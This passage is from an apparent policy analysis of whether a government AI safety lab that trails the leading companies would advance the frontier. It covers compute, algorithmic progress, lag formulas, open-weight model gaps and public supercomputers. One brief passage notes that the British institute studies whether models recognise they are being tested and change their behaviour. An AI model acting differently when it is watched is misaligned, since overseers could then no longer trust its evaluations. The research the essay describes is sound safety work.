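# Whether a government AI safety lab that trails the leading companies advances the frontier

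## The claim that a lab behind the frontier cannot advance it

A handful of private companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and governments worried about these models mostly examine them from outside. Some academics and policymakers want the state to train large models of its own, chiefly to study how such models go wrong and how to make them safer. A state safety lab is a publicly funded body with that job.

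One worry about a government AI safety lab is that it would be another developer training ever larger models in a field that many people already think is moving too fast. Its defenders reply that a lab that stays behind the leading companies cannot advance AI capability, because the best developer's models define the state of the art. This follows from the definition, but whether it is true of an actual lab depends on two assumptions that both need checking.

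### What governments have now

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models (large models that can do many kinds of task), with £100 million to help the country "build and adopt" safe AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested that the taskforce might even develop frontier systems. Instead it came to test other developers' models, and after three changes of name it is now the AI Security Institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups it with its American and Japanese counterparts as technical government bodies that have a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. Their central activity is evaluation, running a model through tasks to find out what it can do in areas such as cyberattack or biological weapons.

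The AI Security Institute describes its work as researching the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. In practice, much of this work is adversarial. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's roughly 100 staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. They report the gaps to the company, which then tries to fix them.

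Published budget figures differ. In May 2026, The New York Times put the government's backing at £360 million (about $480 million). In September, Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* said the lab had received £240 million in 2025 and had an annual budget of about £66 million. The £360 million and £240 million totals probably cover different periods. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million.

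The American body is far smaller. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes it as a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Araujo and colleagues recorded the same $10 million for 2024–25. A House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian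 newspaper Vedomosti, puts the proposed funding at $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. In late November the bill's supporters still hoped to pass it before the new Congress sat.

None of these sums would keep a lab close to the leading companies. In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited Anthropic's four-year, $5 billion plan to compete with OpenAI as an indication of what keeping up costs. So a state safety lab that kept up would have to be a new institution or a much larger version of an existing one.

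### Why train models instead of testing them

The best scientific reason for a government lab to train its own model is probably that it would know exactly how that model was trained. The New York Times reports that the British institute's researchers do not learn how companies train and create their top models. They can test the finished model, but if it behaves badly, they have little evidence about which part of the training caused the behaviour. With its own model, a lab can change one part of the training, train again and see whether the bad behaviour goes away.

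In a letter that the British prime minister cited in November 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This is a reason to do more safety research, but it does not yet favor any particular kind of institution to do it.

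Other reasons are more political. Chatham House, a London policy institute, collected several in an essay on the idea of a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory that 23 states fund together. Proponents want less dependence on private labs and more of the public goods that companies may undersupply, such as benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and auditing tools. They also want researchers to have somewhere to work other than a big technology firm. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, has argued that an international research body could do safer AI research in a controlled setting, without the profit motive.

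The claim about followers matters only for a lab that trains models, and not everyone who uses the CERN label wants one that does. Chatham House notes that some would have the institution study safety and build nothing. Ho and colleagues propose an "AI Safety Project" with a great deal of computing power and engineering staff, which would get its models by agreement with the companies, and a separate "Frontier AI Collaborative", which might develop its own. They cite Samuel Hammond's 2023 call for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety" as a proposal for safety research at similar scale. The British government also relies on companies' models at present. Its planned AI Biosecurity Lab will have up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is more than the new money for the AI Security Institute.

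### The argument from the maximum

The frontier is the highest general capability that any developer's model has reached by a given date. The developer of that model is the leader, and the others are followers. A follower's lag is how long after the leader it reaches a given level of capability.

Defined this way, the frontier is a maximum over all developers, so a lab below that maximum does not change it. In this strongest form, the claim does not depend on the state lab's size, speed or intentions. The lab can train enormous models and improve every month without moving the frontier, as long as another developer is ahead.

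This example uses invented scores for the models of one company and one state lab. The scores are on a single scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into one number per model. The company starts at 150 and gains 15 points a year. The state lab stays twelve months behind it.

| Years from start | Company, undisturbed | State lab | Frontier with both | Company, if the lab's presence speeds it up by a tenth |
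|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 135 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 | 165 | 150 | 165 | 166.5 |
| 2 | 180 | 165 | 180 | 183 |

The second and fourth columns show that the state lab has gained 30 points in two years and that the frontier is exactly where the company would have taken it alone. The lab's marginal capability is therefore zero, where marginal capability means the difference the lab makes to the frontier's level at a given date, or to the date at which the frontier reaches a given level.

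The last column shows how the claim can fail even if the lab never takes the lead. Suppose the company notices a publicly funded competitor and works a little faster, gaining 16.5 points a year instead of 15. After two years the frontier is at 183 instead of 180, having passed 180 about two months early, and the state lab is still far behind.

It helps to write this down. Let L₀(t) be the company's level at date t in a world without the state lab, L₁(t) its level in a world with the lab, and S(t) the lab's own level. (With several companies, L₀ and L₁ stand for the best of them.) The lab's marginal capability at date t is then

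max(L₁(t), S(t)) − L₀(t).

If the lab stays behind, S(t) never exceeds L₁(t), and the expression simplifies to L₁(t) − L₀(t). If the company's path is also the same with the lab as without it, L₁ equals L₀ and the difference is zero. The claim needs both assumptions. Defenders tend to mention that the lab stays behind, but that alone does not determine whether the lab's effect is positive or negative.

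The first assumption is partly about resources. Developers need training compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so a more informative measure is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from those algorithms. A state lab would rely largely on public compute, which is capacity that governments own or pay for, such as national supercomputers. It could also take shortcuts by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) or by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Both shortcuts depend on a model that someone else has already built, which gives some, but limited, reassurance that a lab using them would not advance the frontier.

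But the claim assumes that the lab will stay behind, which depends on the leading companies' pace as well as its own. Suppose the companies adopt pacing, meaning that they deliberately slow or pause capability development so that safety work can catch up. If they pause entirely and the state lab continues, a twelve-month lag disappears in twelve months. A smaller problem is that "behind" refers to general capability, and a lab that trails on an overall score could still be first in a narrower skill that it works on especially hard.

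The second assumption concerns how other people react, and their reaction could move the frontier either way. A new competitor might hurry the leader. It might also slow the leader down by hiring its engineers or buying chips, which Chatham House notes are in short supply. Ho and colleagues speculate that a technologically strong neutral coalition could make an AI race between states less destabilising, since falling behind would then matter less. They are discussing the Collaborative, not their safety project, but their point suggests that L₁ could be lower than L₀. The second assumption matters partly because, if the argument from the maximum needed only the first, it would show that no follower in the industry advances the frontier. Even the second-placed company could say that it contributes nothing, and anyone who finds that hard to believe already doubts that leaders ignore the competitors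 behind them.

### Three things that "adding capability" can mean

Critics who say that a state lab "adds capability" may mean that the frontier will be higher at some date than it would have been, or that the world will sooner reach a particular level, such as a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. While the frontier keeps rising, these describe the same shift. In the table, being three points higher at year two is equivalent to reaching 180 two months early. Which measure to quote depends on the concern, and people who want time to prepare will care about dates.

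A separate objection is proliferation, because the lab would be one more organisation holding near-frontier models. The argument from the maximum does not address this. In the example, the number of organisations with a model at 150 or above rises from one to two at the end of the first year, even though the frontier does not move. A second holder creates another place from which someone can steal the model's parameters, and another group of people who decide how to use it. Ho and colleagues raise this kind of concern about both of their institutions. Participants in the safety project might copy a company's model or learn how to replicate it, and the Collaborative might spread dangerous technology while sharing the benefits. However, a government that thinks too few organisations control the technology might count a second holder as a gain.

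The argument is about models, so it also doesn't cover the research a lab publishes. If researchers at a trailing lab publish a better training method, the leader can adopt it at once, and how much the leader gains doesn't depend on how well the lab's own models score. Ho and colleagues have good reasons for wanting their project's safety insights made public, but some safety methods could also make models more capable.

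### Who comes close to saying it

Writers seldom argue for the full claim at length, but parts of it appear in work on other questions. Chatham House comes close to the first assumption when it says that a public institution focused on safer systems would be unlikely to control the most capable ones itself. It treats this as a handicap and makes no claim about advancing the frontier. Ho and colleagues list model access and the diversion of talent as the main challenges for a safety project. They do not list a faster frontier, but their project borrows its models, so the question hardly arises.

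Some people who would prefer binding international limits on AI, with a body to verify them, are more critical of a new public lab. They expect that it would remain generations behind unless the companies pause, and that it would do little for safety because enforcement and political will are scarce, not research. They share the defenders' first assumption, that the lab would trail the companies, but count it against the lab. They also say explicitly that this assumes no pause, which defenders usually leave unstated.

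### The cost of staying behind

Even if a lag makes the lab harmless, it may also make the lab less useful, to a degree that depends on the research. Ho and colleagues observe that evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) can be done through an API, the remote connection customers use to send requests to a model. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model that produce its behaviour, needs the model's parameters and architecture but may not need the latest model. Chatham House agrees about interpretability but is less sure about evaluations, because designing them may require the ability to copy the company's model, which an API does not allow.

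A government lab gains little for evaluation by training its own model. The New York Times recounts that when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public for fear of its hacking ability, the British institute got access and used that access to release findings six days after the announcement. A state lab with only its own model, a year older than Mythos, would have had nothing to contribute, because the question was about Mythos.

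A trailing lab looks most worthwhile for interpretability research and for experiments that vary the training itself. The "may" in Ho and colleagues' sentence still matters, because some of the behaviour that worries researchers could depend on capability. The British institute, for example, studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour accordingly. If only models above a certain level of capability do this well, a lab twelve months behind first sees the problem in its own models a year after the leader did. By then, the public may have been using such models for most of a year. A three-month lag would be a much smaller problem.

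The need to recruit also gives a trailing lab a reason to catch up. Chatham House warns that being "behind the curve" could make public bodies less attractive to researchers, and the state cannot easily make up for that with pay. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the British institute earn at most £145,000, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. A director who wants relevant results and good people therefore has two reasons to ask for a larger model every year, which undermines the assumption that the lab will stay behind.

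## How far behind a follower stays, and what sets the distance

How much the lab would gain from training a larger model every year depends on why it was behind. A follower may have less training compute than the leader, or it may get better algorithms later. Building on the leader's published methods or on its models shortens the distance, because it takes the follower further than its own compute and ideas would.

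### Less compute and later algorithms

Near the frontier, compute seems to matter most. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimate how much the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, depend on training compute, release date and developer. For the top-scoring models, compute accounts for 80–90% of performance. Between the best model at the start of their data (Meta's Llama 2 70B) and the best at the end (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. They conclude that developers without superior access to compute are likely to fall behind. However, their data stop in March 2025, and they calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it trained on,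 so they probably miss much of the training that the newest models received after pretraining.

A leader can also keep a better training method secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how cheaply trained models catch up with expensive ones, acknowledges that catch-up could slow substantially if companies kept their methods secret effectively. But secrets get out when researchers change jobs or talk to each other, and outsiders can sometimes work a method out from public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing within seven months of its release. OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, and several developers followed with their own within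 months. A follower that understood the method on release day would still have to train a new model, which might take three months.

### A formula for the lag

If the leader's training compute grows by a factor of c each year and its algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a, its effective compute grows by a factor of ca each year. Suppose a follower trains with k times less compute and uses the algorithms the leader had d years earlier, which were less efficient by a factor of aᵈ. The follower's effective compute is then k·aᵈ times smaller than the leader's.

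If capability depends only on effective compute, the follower is now where the leader was when the leader's effective compute was smaller by that same factor. Call that interval L years. Then

(ca)ᴸ = k·aᵈ,

and taking logarithms gives

L = (ln k + d ln a) / ln(ca).

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. A common estimate is that algorithms improve threefold a year. With c = 5 and a = 3, a follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute and gets new algorithms immediately is ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months, behind. If the algorithms arrive six months late, the lag is about 13 months. With half the leader's compute and no delay, it is about 3 months.

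These lags stay constant only if k does, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has to multiply its own compute by five every year just to remain 10 months behind. If a government buys one machine and never enlarges it, then after a year the leader has five times as much compute as before, k has gone from 10 to 50, and the lag has grown to about 17 months. After two years the lag is about 24 months. The lab's models still improve because algorithms improve, but the lab falls about another seven months behind each year. On these numbers, a lab that bought compute only once would stay behind even if no rule required it to.

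### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others (a different Ho from the one who proposed the AI Safety Project). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is equivalent to a gain of roughly two- to sixfold a year. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain over the year and a half or so between their first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year.

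Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale, using the approach that produces the ECI. It estimates how much capability extra compute adds from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a constant training recipe, and attributes the rest of the frontier's progress to better algorithms. Its central estimate of algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, but the estimates range from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama family is used. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published figures and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It also mentions a criticism that one of its author's earlier estimates could be up to nine times too fast.

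The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. It tracks, for each of several capability levels, the model that has reached that level with the least training compute so far. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year at the median and about 60-fold by a weighted average. The author expects a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an interval of 2 to 200.

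Here are the lags in months, with compute still growing fivefold a year:

| Algorithmic progress per year (a) | Half the compute, no delay | A tenth of the compute, no delay | A tenth, algorithms six months late | A fiftieth, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| 20 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 8 |

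The estimates of *a* differ by a factor of 30, but the lag for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute only changes from 12 months to 5, because the lag depends on the logarithm of *a*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates directly that effective compute grows tenfold a year, a deliberately conservative figure that gives the same follower a lag of one year.

When algorithms improve quickly, late access to them matters more. For a follower with a tenth of the compute, a six-month delay adds two months to the lag in the top row of the table and more than four months in the bottom row. As *a* grows without limit, *L* approaches *d*, so if nearly all progress came from algorithms, a follower's lag would depend almost entirely on how long the leader could keep its methods secret. A state lab that hired people from the leading companies could then get very close to them with quite modest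 compute.

I would not put too much weight on the bottom rows, though, because MIRI's method counts any cheap model that reaches a level, including models that got there by copying a stronger one. That may be the right measure for a follower that also copies, but the lower estimates are probably better for a state lab that wants to train everything itself.

### What copying can do

The most direct form of copying is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) this way, compared with the roughly 4 billion that are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model into a smaller one.

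The compute saved by copying varies a lot by test. Distilling R1 into smaller models from Alibaba cut the compute needed several times over on hard science questions and by orders of magnitude on a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI thinks the gain across a broad range of skills is "several-fold", but calls the evidence patchy. If copying cuts the compute needed by a factor of four, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute performs as if k were 2.5. With a = 3, its lag then falls from 10 months to 4.

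But distillation has limits. Smaller models learn less from it. R1 scores 71.5% on the science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. To reason well across many kinds of task, the follower probably still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A leader can also withhold its best model from customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, leaving a follower only the older models to learn from.

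It is easier still to start from an open-weight model, which puts a lab at the level of the best one released, however small its own computer. A lab that buys a computer only once therefore doesn't fall behind without limit, as long as some company keeps releasing strong open-weight models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper about a leader and a rival state, models this kind of catching up by assuming that knowledge spreading from the leader closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month. If the leader gains v points a month, the follower gains u by its own efforts, and the fraction is δ, the gap stops growing once it reaches (v − u)/δ. With invented values of 1.25 points for v, 0.75 points for u and 10% for δ, this is 5 points, or four months of the leader's progress.

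In that model, the spreading stops once the follower catches up, because there is nothing left to copy. This is probably the best support for the first assumption. But Epoch AI adds that catching up by copying makes it easier for the follower to overtake the leader later with an original idea.

Copying also weakens the scientific case for a state safety lab. If the lab starts from a company's open-weight model, or from a large set of another model's outputs, it again doesn't know where some of the behaviour came from. So the scientific case is probably strongest for the labs that copy least, and those labs would lag further behind.

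### What the formula leaves out

The k in the formula compares training runs, but developers use most of their compute for experiments to find out which methods work. Some methods that look good in small tests fail in large ones. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, even though they can copy from others. A state lab that used all its compute for one large run could have a respectable k and still do badly, because it would have had no compute left to find good methods.

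The formula also leaves out staff. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for living costs, and well above the maximum for most staff at the British institute. Weaker staff might show up in the formula as a longer delay d, or as permanently lower efficiency.

A follower also needs data for post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, in which it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and practice environments for their models. Estimates of a follower's lag barely cover this stage because companies publish so little about it. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI suggests that better data, rather than better algorithms, accounts for most of the measured gains. If so, a state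 lab with every published algorithm could still be well behind until it bought or built comparable data.

The formula also assumes that an algorithm helps large and small training runs equally. According to Epoch AI, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The experiments were tiny by current standards, so they are weak evidence about frontier models. But if the pattern holds, a follower with less compute gains less from each new method, and the formula underestimates its lag.

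This would be worst for a lab with a fixed amount of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which new algorithms only help developers who keep adding compute, so a lab that stops adding it eventually stops improving. But the paper suggests that the industry may have found methods that suit large runs because it was scaling up. Researchers with a permanent limit on compute might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

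### Measured lags

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Open-weight developers are a reasonable stand-in for a government lab because most have much less compute than the leaders and copy from them where they can.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January. The average gap was 8 ECI points. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because ECI scores are uncertain, it re-estimated them many times from resampled data and counted the open model as level if it won at least 5% of these comparisons. If the open model must have the higher score to count as level, the lag grows to six months. An earlier analysis,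 covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of three months.

The four-month figure also understates the follower's lag because it is counted only from the date a clearly better closed model appears. GPT-5 reached 150.0 points on 7 August 2025, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed it with 151.6 on 20 April 2026, a lag of more than eight months. The two scores are close enough that this estimate could easily be off by some months, but I would treat four months as the low end.

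The formula also fits one comparison in Epoch AI's figures badly. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 with an estimated one-eleventh of the training compute. For algorithms alone to explain this, efficiency would have had to improve more than a hundredfold a year, faster than any estimate in the table above. Part of the gap may come from an error in the compute figure for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative. The rest could come from distillation, or from Kimi K2.5 doing unusually well on public benchmarks.

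Some evidence supports the benchmark explanation. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The paper also warns that the gap can be overstated, because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag of leading open-weight models on cyber skills alone at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models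 from four months before. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched a closed model from almost seven months before. One of these attacks takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute trusts the network result less because it has fewer of these tests.

Newer figures are at the upper end. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a lag in cyber capabilities of 6–7 months for GLM-5.3. In September, it listed a lag of about 7 months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of furniture assembly.

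A follower can be close to the leaders on general benchmarks but much further behind in a skill that worries governments, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 seems to show. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks. The British and American government institutes then tested it together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was the best open-weight model yet on offensive cyber tasks, but far behind the American leaders.

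### Released models and internal ones

All of these figures compare public models, but the frontier includes models that a company has trained and not yet released. If the leader holds a model back for four months and the follower releases its own at once, a measured lag of four months is really eight. If the follower also holds its models back, the measured lag is off by only the difference between the two delays.

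Release delays can be long. OpenAI announced o3, its second reasoning model, in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, nearly four months later. That is as long as the entire lag Epoch AI measured, and OpenAI must have had some version of the model before the announcement.

A state lab with a model slightly better than anything on sale might therefore still be behind. This helps the defenders' claim, but neither the lab nor anyone else outside the companies could confirm it without their cooperation. The difference may also grow. Epoch AI expects leaders to increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research, and a follower cannot do that with a model it has no access to.

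### Followers that caught up

A follower with much less compute usually stays behind. Followers with comparable compute have a less consistent record, and the leaders are close together. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale. The frontier gains 0.55 units a year, so the main companies were a few months apart. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used data from a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They found that developers improve most in the categories where they trail, and that the top of the rankings is getting more crowded.

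Anthropic is the most awkward case for anyone who relies on a safety lab staying behind. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021 as a safety-focused company, wary of speeding up capabilities. In early 2024 its Claude 3 Opus took the lead on the ECI by a small margin. On the scale used by Ho, Denain and colleagues, it scored 1.67 against 1.60 for the original GPT-4, a difference of about six weeks of frontier progress. GPT-4 was by then a year old and the best public score had hardly moved since its release, so Anthropic didn't need a large improvement to pass it. A follower can therefore overtake a leader that has a slow year, even if no one has agreed to a pause.

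xAI started in 2023 and soon ran one of the largest computing clusters in the world. By July 2025, its Grok 4 matched o3 on the ECI. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored somewhat higher, even though Grok 4 had used five to eight times as much training compute, by Epoch AI's rough estimates. With that much more compute and equally good algorithms, the formula would have put xAI seven to nine months ahead. Compute got xAI to the frontier quickly, but the company seems to have used it inefficiently.

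Meta struggled to keep up despite spending heavily. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that Meta's largest Llama 3 model took more than a year to match GPT-4. Meta recovered after a hiring spree, and its Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI in April 2026, about what Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. This is at least consistent with Meta having lacked the right people and methods, since it had plenty of compute throughout.

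Anthropic probably did better than the other two because it had both. Its founders already knew how OpenAI trained models, so its d was close to zero, and it raised billions of dollars to keep k small. Its good intentions did not keep it behind. I am inferring this from three companies, and outsiders know little about how they work.

Individual models also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for company and release date, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times more out of its compute than one at the 10th. That gap is larger than a tenfold difference in compute, although the sample includes many small models and the gap is probably narrower at the frontier. A state lab with half the leader's compute could therefore take the lead with one unusually good training run. With a tenth, it would need much more luck. Its chances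 would fall every year if its compute did not grow.

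## Whether public computing power could bring a state lab to the frontier

Governments already own some of the largest computers in the world, so a state lab would start with some computing power. How close these machines could bring it to the frontier depends on how many modern chips they contain and how much of the time the lab could have them to itself.

### What is running in late 2026

Britain's main public AI machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most developers use to train large models). Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 of the same generation. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) listed JUPITER as operational in November 2025. A year later it was fifth on the Top500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, according to The Vanguard USA's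 *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026).

A Chinese machine leads the Top500 ranking, and the US Department of Energy owns the next three: El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora. But the Top500 measures speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The department's newest AI machine, Lux, opened to scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026. Its Top500 score is only about a sixth of Frontier's. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) calculates from the published specifications that Lux has roughly 4,030 AMD GPUs.

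The department's larger AI machines are less certain. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* (2025) describes two at Argonne National Laboratory with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips: Equinox, with 10,000, and Solstice, with 100,000. Equinox was due in the first half of 2026, but Argonne does not appear to have announced that it is open. Solstice had no date. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Argonne was asking companies how they could help build and finance a centre with 100,000 GPUs. This may be Solstice under another name or a separate project. The department also expects machines called Mission in 2027 and Vision in 2028, according to *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026).

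The European Union plans "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each. Abecassis and colleagues expected five of them by 2027. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on what it would cost mid-sized countries to build a frontier lab, Leicht (2026) complained in June that the European Commission had weakened the idea. It seems safest to treat the gigafactories as plans.

### How large a training run they could support

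A rough estimate of a machine's largest training run multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, by the share of that speed that training achieves in practice, and by the length of the run. The chips in Isambard-AI and JUPITER can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. With 40% utilisation and a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip contributes

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

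Blackwell chips and the AMD chips in Lux are about 2.5 times as fast, so each contributes about 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Machine | Chips | Status in late 2026 | 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,400 | Running | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Lux (US) | 4,000, newer | Running | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 24,000 | Running | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Equinox (US) | 10,000, newer | Due early 2026, opening unconfirmed | 9 × 10²⁵ |
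| One EU gigafactory | 100,000 | Planned for 2027 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ with older chips, 9 × 10²⁶ with newer |
| Solstice (US) | 100,000, newer | Planned, no date | 9 × 10²⁶ |

Training partly in 8-bit arithmetic, as some developers do, could raise the figures in the last column by up to a factor of two. Published speeds can mislead by much more. Nvidia advertises 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox together, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second per chip, eight times the figure used here. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* points out that Nvidia almost certainly measured this with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers.

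Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, and that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. In theory, Isambard-AI could repeat the training run for GPT-4, the leading model in March 2023. JUPITER could do about four times as much computation, but less than a fifth of what Grok 3 used. A gigafactory with the older chips would fall somewhat short of Grok 3's total, and one with Blackwells would exceed Grok 4's by more than half.

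GPT-5 is a better comparison than Grok 4 because it performed better with an eighth to a fifth of the compute, or between 6 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. JUPITER, a public European supercomputer, could do that much computation in about 100 days. In theory, it could therefore match the final training run of GPT-5, the best model of August 2025.

No public estimate exists of the training compute used for the closed frontier models of 2026, so it has to be extrapolated from earlier models. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a frontier model in November 2026 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, starting from the low estimate for GPT-5, or about 4 × 10²⁷, starting from Grok 4. A 100-day run on JUPITER would use 6 to 50 times less. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the lag formula puts a lab with exclusive use of JUPITER 8 to 17 months behind.

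A gigafactory with 100,000 Blackwell chips at the end of 2027 would do better, putting a lab 4 to 14 months behind the frontier, and newer chips would narrow the gap further. A lab only 4 months behind could take the lead with one good training run. But the range is so wide that a government planning such a machine today can't know whether it would be enough to take the lead.

Pooling the existing machines would not change much. Abecassis and colleagues cite data that Epoch AI had collected by October 2025 on public and private AI computing clusters. The six G7 countries other than the United States together had the equivalent of 79,000 JUPITER-generation chips, and the United States had 1,079,000. If all 79,000 had worked on one model for 100 days, they would have performed about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little over half the computation used to train Grok 4.

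### Why a lab would get less than the machine can do

A state lab would rarely have a whole machine for 100 days. The best available check is a model that researchers have in fact trained on public compute. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained Apertus on Alps, a public machine with more than 10,000 chips of the same generation as JUPITER's, and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Training a model of this type takes about six operations per parameter per token, so

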